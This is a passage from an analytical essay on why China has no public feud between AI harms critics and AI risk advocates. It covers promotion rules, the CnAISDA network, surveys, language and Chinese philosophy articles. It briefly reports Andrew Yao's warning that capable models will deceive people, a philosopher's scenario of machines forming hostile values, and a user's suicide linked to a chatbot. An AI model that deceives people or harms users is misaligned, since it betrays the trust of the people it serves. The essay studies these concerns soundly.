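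A public quarrel doesn't always need foundation money, as the feud over GM food showed. That feud also suggests that if American donors had been bolder, a Chinese safety institute that depended on Coefficient Giving's money would have been easy to accuse of serving American companies. The accusers would more likely have been nationalists than scholars of algorithmic bias.

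## Careers in state-linked universities, institutes and companies

Without foundations to pay them, most Chinese experts on AI's dangers work for employers that depend on the party-state. Tsinghua University employs Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who have signed warnings about extinction, and Lao Dongyan, a law professor who criticised state surveillance. Zeng Yi, who fears that AGI will surpass human intelligence, works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Sun Ping, who studied how algorithms govern delivery riders, works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities tend to follow national goals.

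State-linked employers could discourage a feud without forbidding one. If they reward scholars for advice that officials can use but not for discrediting colleagues, ambitious scholars have a reason to focus on giving advice.

### What counts towards promotion

Universities award the titles of associate professor and professor under their own rules, which follow national guidance. In its guidance on evaluating university teachers, the Education Ministry called evaluation the "baton" that directs their effort and the basis for hiring, pay and discipline. The central Party and government offices also called evaluation a "baton" in their 2018 guidance on evaluating talent, which put the Party in charge of the process.

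In a December 2020 opinion, the Education Ministry told universities to stop judging social scientists mainly by their journal papers. It complained that universities neglected books, advisory reports for policymakers and outstanding online work, and gave them until the end of May 2021 to report on their progress. Two years later, in a notice on professional titles, the human resources ministry listed policy advice, technical skill and academic influence among the things evaluators should consider.

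Much of this advice takes the form of internal reports (*neican*), which scholars write for officials and do not publish. An official who finds a report useful may write a comment on it (*pishi*), perhaps asking a ministry to look into the matter. Universities can treat the comment as proof that the research influenced policy.

Henan Normal University's 2023 promotion rules put a high value on leaders' written comments on policy advice. To become a professor, a scholar in the humanities or social sciences must meet the university's ordinary requirements and at least one of a list of further conditions. One is leading a general project of the National Social Science Fund, the main state funder in these fields. Another is leading a piece of policy advice that a national leader commented on in writing and a central state body adopted. To become an associate professor, a comment from the top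 official of a province or ministry is enough, if the provincial leadership or a national ministry adopted the advice. Candidates who rely on advice alone must also defend its scholarly merit before a university committee.

Southwest Jiaotong University's 2022 rules give advice much less weight. Candidates for posts in basic and applied research must have led large research projects and published several papers in highly ranked journals. They also need one achievement from a long list, which includes an advisory report adopted by a province or ministry. People who both teach and do research must also have grants and papers. These two sets of rules show that a leader's comment can help a career, but that at some universities it can't replace ordinary academic work. They don't show how much internal reports matter on average, because China has more than a thousand universities.

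The National Social Science Fund, which operates under the Party's propaganda department, has long published yearly guides to suggested topics, although grant applicants can usually propose their own. The guides influence which AI dangers scholars study, but they wouldn't stop a grant holder from attacking a colleague.

Scientists can also earn credit by writing technical standards. Southwest Jiaotong counts this work among its optional achievements, and Henan Normal lets scientists qualify for a professorship by leading work on two new national standards. An AI researcher who takes this route has to agree on a text with people who may worry about different dangers. Serving on an expert committee has a similar effect, though the main reward is probably access to officials. Zeng sits on the national AI governance committee that Xue has chaired.

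### An illustration: three ways to object

A hypothetical associate professor of sociology works under rules like Henan Normal's and believes that talk of catastrophe distracts officials from the problems of surveillance and the treatment of delivery riders. The gains below are drawn mostly from university rules, while the costs are partly guesses about how colleagues and officials would react.

| | Likely gain | Likely cost |
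|---|---|---|
| Attack Yao's warnings on Weibo | Public attention, but no credit towards promotion | Resentment among senior colleagues; deletion or discipline if the post turns to state surveillance |
| Write a journal article | A publication that also supports grant applications | Months of work, and cautious editors if the subject is surveillance |
| Send an internal report | A professorship condition met, if a national leader comments and a central body adopts the advice | No reward if officials ignore it, and no public credit |

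Some newspaper and online writing does count. Under one set of Wuhan University criteria, signed theoretical articles in the People's Daily and other official newspapers count as research, but news reports and popular science do not. Xi'an Jiaotong University includes Qiushi in a list of authoritative journals. Southwest Jiaotong lets its student counsellors count one outstanding piece on a central media website as a journal paper. A post on a professor's own account would meet none of these criteria.

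University discipline can also hold back a professor's career. National guidance on academic titles puts personal conduct first, and under Wenzhou University's promotion standards, poor political conduct can rule a candidate out. A public reprimand or warning delays an application by one year, and a demerit or heavier penalty delays it by two. But a university seems unlikely to punish someone for belittling Yao's warnings. Lao's experience suggests that the danger would come from what the professor said about the police.

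A journal article on delivery riders' working hours would be safer for a professor, and easier to publish, than one on surveillance. In a 2020 opinion, the Education Ministry described social science papers as having a "distinct ideological" character, which gives editors a reason to check more than their scholarship. In the article on riders, the professor could add a paragraph arguing that AI governance research spends too much effort on hypothetical disasters. The paragraph would carry little risk, but it would also bring little benefit, and a reviewer who disagreed might ask the professor to remove it.

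An internal report to officials brings a professor a larger reward than any other single piece of writing. Officials who read about exhausted delivery riders will want to know what to do, so they are more likely to adopt a report that proposes compulsory rest breaks than one that complains about scientists who fear superintelligence. A professor could still include that complaint, but only the report's readers would see it. Career incentives may therefore move some disagreement out of public view without reducing it.

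In each case, the professor can pursue the complaint about riders without attacking anyone. Only the Weibo post would benefit much from an attack, because fights attract readers. Western critics can turn that attention into book contracts, donations or a new institute, as Timnit Gebru did after leaving Google. The imaginary professor would find that much harder in China.

### CnAISDA and its members

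Institutions in China have also competed over AI safety, but mainly for official recognition. After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, several Chinese groups wanted to run a counterpart. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later led a new institute in Beijing. Shanghai had its own candidates, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, report that the people involved seemed to be debating what form the institute should take and who should lead it.

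The resulting network, CnAISDA, included several of the competitors. It debuted in Paris in February 2025, at an event hosted by Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, belongs to the same ministry but has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that the center may provide administrative support, or represent industry's interests alongside those of safety researchers.

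Fu Ying has been CnAISDA's main public voice. Yao brings scientific prestige and Xue brings his ties to the State Council, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The other leaders on its website are Zeng, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory, Wei Kai of the academy under the industry ministry, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua. In 2025 the association had no staff or budget of its own, so its leaders depended on their home institutions for salaries. An official at the state economic planner has confirmed that the government backs the association.

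Singer and colleagues conclude that the government avoided choosing a winner, and that each member gained standing from the successful launch while keeping its independence. A member would probably gain little by persuading officials that another member's concern was trivial, since the association's standing depends on all of them. People worried about catastrophe also need allies, because they are a minority in policy circles focused on development. The association's name includes both goals, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese.

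The launch document is just as broad. It calls for action against disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime, for help to developing countries, and for warning thresholds on systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", but it doesn't mention discrimination, surveillance or job loss. CnAISDA's members have added dangers to one another's lists, but mostly ones that the state already recognised. The document is poor evidence that AI harms critics and AI risk advocates have settled their differences, because it includes few of the critics' main concerns.

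Members do argue in public. In a South China Morning Post article, Fu challenged Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Bengio is a Canadian scientist outside the network, and Fu's position suited Chinese companies, many of which release their models openly.

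By July 2026 the members had also begun to specialise. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues about the World AI Conference in Shanghai, described the Shanghai laboratory as building the tools for testing advanced models. Tsinghua and Zeng's institute concentrated on defining which risks to test for and how to include them in rules. A longer list of dangers therefore gives everyone more work. The arrangement may also cause new disputes, since the Shanghai laboratory develops models itself and could be judging its competitors' products.

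### Founders and employees

American AI executives talk freely about the future of civilisation. Elon Musk has predicted that AI will make work optional and money irrelevant, and OpenAI has published proposals for industrial policy. Their Chinese counterparts say much less. Wang writes that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews. Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, says in every interview that he builds humanoid robots because they make money.

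Wang attributes this restraint to experience. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view for years after criticising financial regulators. More recently, the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta, and then blocked the deal. Neither case involved a warning about AI's dangers. Founders could still conclude that prominence is risky, though Wang doesn't quote any who say they have.

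Local governments also help start-ups by offering office space and some computing power, and companies often describe access to city and provincial leaders as the most valuable support, according to Graylin and colleagues. Those leaders' evaluations depend on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. A founder who predicted mass unemployment or the end of humanity would be telling them that the industry they support threatens those results. Some founders still speak up, including Lee Kai-Fu, who called for more safety research in 2023, months after founding an AI company.

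Graylin's contacts at the 2026 conference said that Chinese laboratories treat safety mostly as a matter of complying with rules they already find burdensome, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Several developers argued that American chip restrictions made AI less safe because laboratories short of computing power test less thoroughly. They wanted Washington to ease the restrictions, so they had a reason to say this to American visitors. Their account of their own priorities is more believable because it doesn't flatter them.

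When companies do make promises about catastrophic risk, they tend to make them jointly and through official channels. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments under an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. CnAISDA presented a slightly expanded version at the 2025 conference in Shanghai, but DeepSeek was not on the list. AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed a similar international pledge had fulfilled it, although companies elsewhere also had a patchy record.

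American employees have acted more publicly. Staff at Chinese laboratories are not known to have written anything like "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter on slowing AI. But that letter was easy to sign at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed it himself. Signing an earlier letter was riskier. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public about AI risks, and several withheld their names. Shortly before, journalists had revealed that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees who criticised the company could lose their shares.

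Chinese programmers have also protested together. In 2019, they used GitHub, an American code-sharing site, to campaign against working from nine to nine, six days a week. The campaign named companies and drew support from far beyond China, and several Chinese browsers blocked its page. The programmers were defending their own free time, and most could stay anonymous, whereas an open letter about the dangers of AI asks people to sign their names for a more distant benefit.

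### Do careers explain the silence?

The evidence for this explanation is uneven. University rules show that some institutions reward advice to officials, and interviews support the account of how CnAISDA formed. The claims about company priorities rest on conversations at one conference. The link between these rewards and the absence of attacks on risk advocates is an inference. Singer and colleagues studied how CnAISDA formed and did not ask sociologists why they don't criticize Yao. A scholar who never mentions existential risk may be protecting a career or may find the subject uninteresting.

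State employment doesn't generally stop Chinese academics from arguing with each other. In November 2016 the economists Justin Yifu Lin and Zhang Weiying, who both worked at Peking University's National School of Development, debated industrial policy before a large audience. Lin said the state should have a role in choosing which industries to support, and Zhang called industrial policy a planned economy in disguise. Disputing a central government policy should have been riskier than disagreeing about superintelligence. However, both men were famous, had little left to gain from promotion, and had disagreed about the market for many years.

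Western researchers also have reasons not to offend their employers and funders. Gebru's co-authors at Google stayed anonymous, and risk advocates who depend on a few large donors may hesitate to criticise them. British universities also gain from influencing policy, because effects outside academia made up a quarter of each department's score in the 2021 national research assessment. Britain still has a public feud between harms critics and risk advocates. A British department can earn credit through a public campaign and usually publishes the evidence of its influence, whereas the advice that counts at Henan Normal needs approval from officials. That difference may matter more than the fact that academics seek rewards.

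If concern about promotion restrains scholars, full professors near retirement should be more willing than younger colleagues to call talk of catastrophe a distraction. Senior Chinese academics have spoken bluntly about other matters, including Mei Hong on hype and Cai Fang on jobs. Neither is known to have attacked the risk advocates, although concern about promotion is very unlikely to have held them back. They may still value their access to officials, or they may see no opponents worth attacking.

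## Explanations that do not depend on the political system

Chinese academics who could safely attack the risk advocates may see no reason to. Possible explanations include public opinion, the promises of Chinese companies, rivalry with the United States, the Chinese language and Chinese philosophy, all of which might have similar effects under another government.

### Optimism about AI

If most people expect AI to do them good, anyone who warns about it has a small audience, and AI harms critics and AI risk advocates have little public attention to compete for. Three surveys give some idea of Chinese opinion. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), produced with the University of Melbourne, covers 47 countries. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing group led by Zeng Yi, reports responses collected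 in the days after the pause letter appeared. *Survey* (2024), from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, covers students at China's two most prestigious universities.

| | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47-country survey | Online samples, 48,340 people in all | How AI's benefits compare with its risks "for you personally" | Benefits outweigh risks: China 69%, United States 35% |
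| Pause-letter survey | 566 people across China, online, by 4 April 2023 | Whether to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Yes 27.4%; pause all large models 5.7%; no 30.6%; a pause would not work 29.5% |
| Student survey | 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, 18–20 April 2024 | Whether "AI will do more good than harm for society" | Agree 80%; disagree 7.5% |

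Chinese respondents were more worried about AI than the headline figures suggest. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a short summary of the results for China, reports that only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but 67% were concerned about negative outcomes and 51% had experienced or seen some. No other country had a lower level of concern. Job loss was the main concern in China, or tied for first place.

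The students' optimism also depended on the question. The researchers took one question word for word from an American poll about how much people worried about AI's effects on their daily lives. About 72% of American adults worried little or not at all, compared with 49% of the students. The students were less worried than Americans about the danger to humanity. About 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 44% of Americans in a YouGov poll thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction.

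When asked which AI risk concerned them most, 26.6% of the students chose surveillance or loss of privacy, more than chose any other risk. Existential risk came second, and bias ranked above only the welfare of AI systems. The concerns of both Western camps were therefore present among people likely to become China's next experts, and the results showed no sign that holding one concern meant rejecting the other.

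Respondents to the pause-letter survey also mixed the concerns. People who wanted a pause mentioned opaque models, misuse and unemployment alongside the enslavement or destruction of humanity. Opponents said that the benefits were greater, that China could develop and govern AI at the same time, or that a pause was impossible. Some thought large models were overrated and the fears meaningless, and one objected that the state should not favour them in its investment. The centre's summary of their reasons does not include the complaint that the letter distracted people from present harms.

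That omission is weak evidence, because the survey's design made the complaint less likely to appear. Almost 91% of respondents supported making an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" mandatory for large models used in social services. The question combined ethics and safety, so respondents could not choose between them. The survey was also not neutral about the letter. Zeng had signed it, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a report by MIRI, the institute Eliezer Yudkowsky founded.

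### How far to trust the polls

People who fear the authorities may tell a pollster what they think is acceptable. The students answered anonymously but had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and the researchers admit that they could not easily control for caution. They cite the political scientists Carter, Carter and Schick, who tested how far Chinese citizens hide their opinions. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents approved of the Communist Party, but approval fell to between 50% and 70% when the format concealed each person's answer.

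If answers about AI were that distorted, most of the gap between China and the United States would disappear. They are probably less distorted, because saying that a chatbot's risks outweigh its benefits is not the same as opposing the Party. But the state promotes AI, and respondents know it. The students' top choice was surveillance, which suggests that they were not too afraid to give an awkward answer, though the question did not mention the Chinese government.

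Comparison with other countries is a better check. In the 47-country survey, 74% of respondents in Nigeria and 55% in India, which both hold competitive elections, also thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Half of respondents in emerging economies took this view, compared with 38% in advanced ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cautions that online surveys in emerging economies overrepresent young, urban and educated people. KPMG's researchers say the differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education, but those adjustments don't account for the views of people without internet access.

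High optimism in freer countries makes it more likely that Chinese optimism is partly genuine. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Brian Tse of Concordia AI attributed Chinese optimism to economic growth. He said his parents were born in Fujian province around the 1960s, and that China's output per person had since grown more than 140-fold. People who have lived through such a change, or heard about it from their parents, tend to expect good things from technology.

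An essay in the magazine Asterisk interprets the same polls differently. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs, and officials described the reforms as an irreversible historical tide. The essay borrows the anthropologist Xiang Biao's phrase "last bus" for the resulting fear that anyone who misses a new opportunity will be left behind for good. In 2023, more than 250,000 people in China paid for basic AI courses because they were afraid of becoming obsolete. Someone with this fear can truthfully tell a pollster that AI is beneficial without looking forward to it, just as they might say the same of learning English.

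This reading would help explain the absence of a feud. If people see AI as inevitable, arguing over whether to pause it or whose suffering should come first seems pointless, and it makes more sense to learn to use it. Learning and adapting was the most common recommendation that Mao and Shi-Kupfer found on Zhihu. But the essay's evidence is mostly historical, and it describes workers who had no say in the decisions that put them out of work. That kind of resignation is partly a product of the political system.

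A larger problem with optimism as an explanation for the missing rivalry is that the Western feud involved a few hundred professionals whose concerns were far from those of most voters. The American public shares some of the Chinese students' priorities, and both groups ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction. In the 47-country survey, people in every country were least concerned about either bias or environmental damage. This included the United States, where harms critics had campaigned on both. An optimistic public would therefore not prevent Chinese professionals from having a similar quarrel.

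### Late belief in artificial general intelligence

Western harms critics object to predictions about powerful AI as well as to AI products. In their reply to the pause letter, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors criticized talk of powerful digital minds, much of which came from companies that had made AGI their goal. According to this explanation, Chinese companies concentrated on applications, so critics there had fewer such predictions to object to.

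Tse said that Chinese companies and policymakers discuss when AGI will arrive far less than Western ones do, and that entrepreneurs care more about technological self-sufficiency, useful products and profit. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumption, work, government and international cooperation but does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Chinese researchers also expected AGI later. In a 2023 survey by Zeng's centre, 76% of students and scholars in AI-related fields thought "strong AI" was achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050.

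The focus on products may also affect how people react to new ones. When ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a tool that generates realistic video, some Hollywood writers and film-makers said their jobs were fast becoming obsolete. The Chinese director Jia Zhangke made a short film with it and said he was not worried, The New York Times reported. Bai Guo, a business professor in Shanghai, told the newspaper that Chinese users could already see what AI did for them, while dangers such as unemployment still felt remote.

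Some Chinese laboratories now make predictions as bold as American ones. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference that AGI was a certainty and that the eventual goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek presents AGI as its purpose. One of its researchers, Chen Deli, told a conference in Wuzhen that November that AI could take over much human work within 10 to 20 years, and that technology companies should then help to protect society. A lack of bold predictions is therefore a much better explanation for the years before 2023 than for the years since.

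The content of Wu's speech may partly explain why it did not set off a Western-style public quarrel. He promised superintelligence as a benefit, in a speech meant to attract customers for computing services. The American company heads who signed the extinction statement warned that their own technology might kill everyone, which made critics suspicious. Chinese companies rarely combine the promise with the warning. Chen came closer than Wu, but he spoke mainly about jobs, a subject harms critics would welcome.

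The people who warn of catastrophe in China are mostly scientists outside the large companies. MIRI reports that after the launch of CnAISDA, Andrew Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Harms critics would find it somewhat harder to dismiss his warning as a distraction, because he is a Turing Award winner in his late seventies with no obvious commercial motive.

### Warnings that look foreign

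For more than a century, Chinese leaders and intellectuals have described technological weakness as a cause of national humiliation. Mao Zedong adapted a remark by Stalin into a slogan that Chinese people still repeat, "those who fall behind get beaten". Against that background, an American who urges everyone to slow down arouses suspicion.

American policy has encouraged the suspicion. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that America needed "as large a lead as possible". Nicholas Bequelin writes in The Ideas Letter that when DeepSeek released a strong model despite the controls, a popular post called it a mirror that revealed American hegemony. Many people outside the West share the distrust. The Jamestown Foundation notes that some observers consider Western "doomerism" a First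 World preoccupation, or even an attempt to hold back poorer countries.

The argument from geopolitical rivalry explains why an appeal from San Francisco would find few followers in China, and the reactions to Dario Amodei's proposal in September 2026 fit it well. It does less to explain why Chinese harms critics and risk advocates don't attack each other, because the rivalry ought to make a feud easier to start. A Chinese scholar who disliked talk of extinction could call Yao a mouthpiece for American companies, as opponents of genetically modified food did with Chinese scientists, and nationalists would applaud.

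Yao's and his colleagues' standing, and the way the subject developed, may protect them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, concern about AI risk began with scientists in China, and international events, including the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, then gave it legitimacy there. Economic growth remained the higher priority. By 2026 the leadership was saying that AI must stay under human control, which makes it awkward to call the idea a foreign plot, though critics still call an American pause one.

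The students were not especially suspicious either. Most (61%) disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Some may have been repeating the government's position, and all of them answered more than two years before the hostile exchanges of 2026.

### Words and the people who use them

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, so Chinese officials can discuss hacking, leaked personal data and a system that escapes human control under one heading. A specialist in any of these can claim to work on *anquan* and apply to the same committees. In English, "AI safety" became the name of one camp, which gave people outside it a reason to avoid the phrase.

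*Anquan* covers both safety and security, but the Western quarrel was between safety and ethics, and Chinese has a separate word for ethics, *lunli* (伦理). The German word *Sicherheit* also covers both safety and security, yet AlgorithmWatch, which has offices in Berlin and Zurich, published one of the sharper attacks on longtermism. It did so in English, as part of a largely English-language debate, so the example is only suggestive.

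Bequelin finds another difference in the vocabulary. The Chinese word for "artificial" joins the characters for "person" and "work", which he thinks makes AI sound continuous with other things that people build. The word for "general" in the Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong* (通用), which to him suggests something in wide use, while the English phrase sounds grander. These associations may be real, but people still express fear of AI in Chinese. In 2021, Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun wrote about how AGI could bring catastrophe, but they avoided *tongyong* and called it "strong AI".

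Some of the same people work on both AI ethics and extinction risk, which is better evidence than the shared vocabulary. Zeng, who directs a centre for AI ethics, signed both the extinction statement and the pause letter. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that there would be a risk of AI causing human extinction in both the short and the long term. A harms critic who attacked the risk advocates would be attacking the head of an ethics centre. Xue Lan also does official work on ethics and warns about extinction.

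Many Western researchers also work on both subjects, but they didn't prevent the feud there. Roytburg and Miller classed about half of the authors in their network as "mixed", and people such as Yoshua Bengio write about present and future dangers. The difference may be that in China people with both concerns hold the leading official posts, which would make this explanation depend on how the state chooses its advisers.

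### Calm about machine minds

Some writers trace the difference to philosophy. Bing Song, who edited a collection of essays on AI by Chinese philosophers, has argued that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought does not place human beings at the top of creation as much Western thought does. In these traditions humans live alongside heaven and earth in a world that is always changing, so the arrival of another kind of intelligence seems less like a usurpation. When Nathan, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, interviewed Tse, he wondered whether the idea of a single all-powerful AI echoes the one God of Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and so means less in China. Tse did not address the religious point and instead described the government's plans for applying AI.

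Many Chinese thinkers fear machine minds, so the missing rivalry is hard to attribute to a lack of such fear, which would leave harms critics with few risk advocates to attack. Zeng has said that humans haven't given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". The philosopher Zhao Tingyang wrote in 2018 about AI's "near worries" and its "distant" ones, and considered a self-aware machine a threat to humanity's survival. Half of the students in the 2024 survey thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, although few expected it to threaten the species.

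Philosophical traditions also change slowly, while opinion on AI has shifted within a few years. A tradition more than two thousand years old can't easily explain why Lee Kai-Fu called for safety research in 2023, or why official standards have since added sections on loss of control. It might influence the tone in which Chinese experts express their fears, but nobody has measured that.

### A peculiarity of the English-speaking debate?

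The feud in America and Britain may need explaining, rather than its absence in China, because several features of the two camps are specific to those countries. The previous explanations all assume that China is the unusual case.

One explanation is the culture of the San Francisco Bay Area, where AI researchers had known each other for years and shared a tradition inspired by science fiction. Nathan said that they had all read Yudkowsky, whether or not they agreed with him. When asked whether Chinese AI had a common culture, Tse said that the technology and policy worlds were closely connected in every Chinese hub, whereas Silicon Valley and Washington seemed to him quite separate. Critics in China would have trouble finding a comparable subculture to attack, because the people who worry about AGI mostly work in official institutions.

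Race and gender politics are another possible explanation. Western harms critics often write on behalf of marginalised communities, and Gebru's departure from Google became a dispute about who gets to speak in the industry as well as about a paper. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, says existential risk thinking is strong in Silicon Valley and in work linked to Oxford. Tang also describes a tradition concerned with rights and justice, whose members include Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and a smaller one that opposes concentrated power. This describes where the ideas came from, but it doesn't show that race and gender politics caused the quarrel, and no known study has tested whether they did.

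Twitter helped people trade insults, but it can't have been essential, because Weibo offers much the same opportunities, as the feud over genetically modified food showed. The AI feud has also spread beyond the United States and Britain to AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly in Germany and Switzerland, and Häggström, who is Swedish. Both had read the main texts of the debate, which began in English, so language and shared reading may matter more than nationality.

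Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be good places to test these explanations because all three have competitive elections, independent unions and a freer press than China. If their harms critics and risk advocates also have no public feud, then a country can lack one without repression. No known study makes that comparison, and opinion surveys are a poor substitute because they don't record how experts treat each other.

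The 47-country survey shows that the three societies can't be lumped together. In South Korea, 49% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Japan's 41% was close to Britain's 37%. About 70% of Japanese respondents were worried about AI and only 37% were excited. South Korea was the only one of the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024 where excitement grew, from 57% to 75%. If Japan has no feud, public optimism can't be the reason. KPMG did not survey Taiwan, and Tang's classification covers American and British thinkers but not the debate in Taiwan.

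Even if Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all lack the feud, repression could still explain its absence in China. A Japanese sociologist might ignore talk of superintelligence out of indifference, while a Chinese one might do so out of caution. The comparison also depends on whether the three have enough risk advocates for anyone to attack. The absence of a feud in a country without them would not be evidence of how critics who can speak freely treat risk advocates.

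Taiwan would be the most informative case. People there use the word *anquan* and have inherited much of the same philosophy, but they can form associations and criticise the government. A public feud in Taiwan would count heavily against the explanations from language and philosophy. If Taiwan had well-known people in both groups who never quarrelled, limits on speech would look like a much less important cause of the mainland's lack of a feud.

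## Disagreement in journals, closed meetings and private talk

If Chinese AI harms critics disagree with AI risk advocates but keep quiet out of fear or concern for their careers, the disagreement should appear where speaking is less risky. Philosophy journals have few readers outside universities, so a blunt article attracts less attention than a Weibo post. People in a closed meeting can say things they wouldn't publish. Scholars at foreign universities don't depend on a Chinese employer. If the two camps never formed, disagreement should be as hard to find in these places as in newspapers.

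People face pressure in all of these settings. Chinese editors check political content, participants in closed meetings still have to work with one another, and scholars abroad may have relatives in China or hope to return. A quarrel in a journal would therefore be strong evidence of suppressed hostility, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence that no hostility exists.

### Three articles in a philosophy journal

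The January 2025 issue of the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, a Chinese journal on the philosophy and history of science, opened with a feature on AI ethics. Du Yanyong of Tongji University in Shanghai planned the feature, whose three articles deal with superintelligence, corporate hypocrisy and public opinion. In the West, these subjects would probably attract writers from different camps.

The opening article, *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xia, 2025), criticises attempts to align AI with human values. Xia Yonghong, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, names Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell among the theorists of alignment. Some of his objections could come from a Western harms critic. He argues that people don't share a single set of values and that their values change over time. Aligning machines with the prevailing values, which he says are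 often those of white, middle-class Western men, could further marginalise other people and strengthen whoever operates the machines.

Xia gives these objections one paragraph and spends much more space on a technical objection. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that turns all available resources into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. Xia thinks such a machine would fail because it was too stupid to understand, as any normal person would, that the order didn't include the food supply. Following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, he argues that much common sense is a practical skill that nobody has written down, so a machine can't learn it from rules or text.

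He illustrates the problem with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about robots that must fetch a battery from a room containing a time bomb. The first robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, and the bomb comes with it. The second can work out the consequences of its actions, but is still considering irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the room, when the bomb explodes. The third can separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but runs out of time doing so.

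Xia's solution would probably alarm risk advocates. He thinks a machine will grasp what matters only if it has a vulnerable body it must work to maintain. Such a machine would also form its own values, and it could pose what he calls an existential risk if these were hostile to people. He therefore proposes "value symbiosis", in which people and machines benefit from each other and recognise each other's values. Machines might live in deserts or do dangerous jobs, and people might keep control of something the machines need, such as electricity.

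Xia criticises the risk advocates' main research programme but shares their main fear. He doesn't call catastrophe a distraction, question anyone's motives or dismiss present harms. He also declines to choose between alignment and symbiosis, because he thinks alignment is for today's limited systems and symbiosis is for future superintelligence.

Du wrote the second article, *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance*, with his colleague Yang Jin. Ethics washing means making a show of ethical principles to win trust or avoid regulation. According to the abstract, it combines a hypocritical motive with a false result, and its causes include producers' pursuit of profit and gaps in information. Like many accusations in the Western feud, this one is about motives, and some Western critics suspected the company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement of something similar. In the abstract,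 though, Yang and Du blame the people who make and sell AI and don't mention scientists who warn of catastrophe.

The third article, Zhang, Zhou and Zheng's *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, reports a survey of how sensitive the public is to different values in AI. Respondents were most sensitive to transparency, followed by algorithmic fairness, protection of jobs and responsibility. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should consider these values from the start. They do not use the ranking to argue, as a harms critic could, that experts worry too much about superintelligence.

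### Fudan's report on superintelligence

In July 2026 Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published the report *Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence* for a forum at the World AI Conference. Its advisers include the philosophers Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Liu Yongmou of Renmin University. Liu had called AI alignment a dangerous attempt in a 2024 newspaper article, which Xia cites, but he still advised people who consider superintelligence a practical problem.

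The Fudan group comes close to calling a focus on present harms short-sighted. It calls the view that AI is a mere tool "short-termist" and somewhat harmful, because people who hold it can overlook the dangers of much more powerful systems. It separates "empirical" risks, such as misinformation and misuse, from "ontological" ones, which change how human beings exist, including how they think, form relationships and share the world with machines. The Chinese term for "ontological" risk looks similar to "existential risk" but doesn't simply mean extinction. The group criticises an assumption about technology and doesn't name any harms critics as opponents.

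Yang Qingfeng and colleagues also criticise several works that risk advocates value, including the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, and Concordia AI's framework for managing risks. They object that these works treat dangers as things experts can identify, measure and manage. They think this approach works for ordinary AI but not for superintelligence, which would change the people doing the measuring. Western harms critics usually accuse Bengio's side of exaggerating the danger, whereas the Fudan group thinks that side's methods underestimate it.

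Their main example is a present harm. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American, became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and killed himself two months later, and his father sued Google. A Western harms critic might cite the case as the kind of suffering that talk of future catastrophe distracts from, but the Fudan group sees it as an early sign of the ontological danger.

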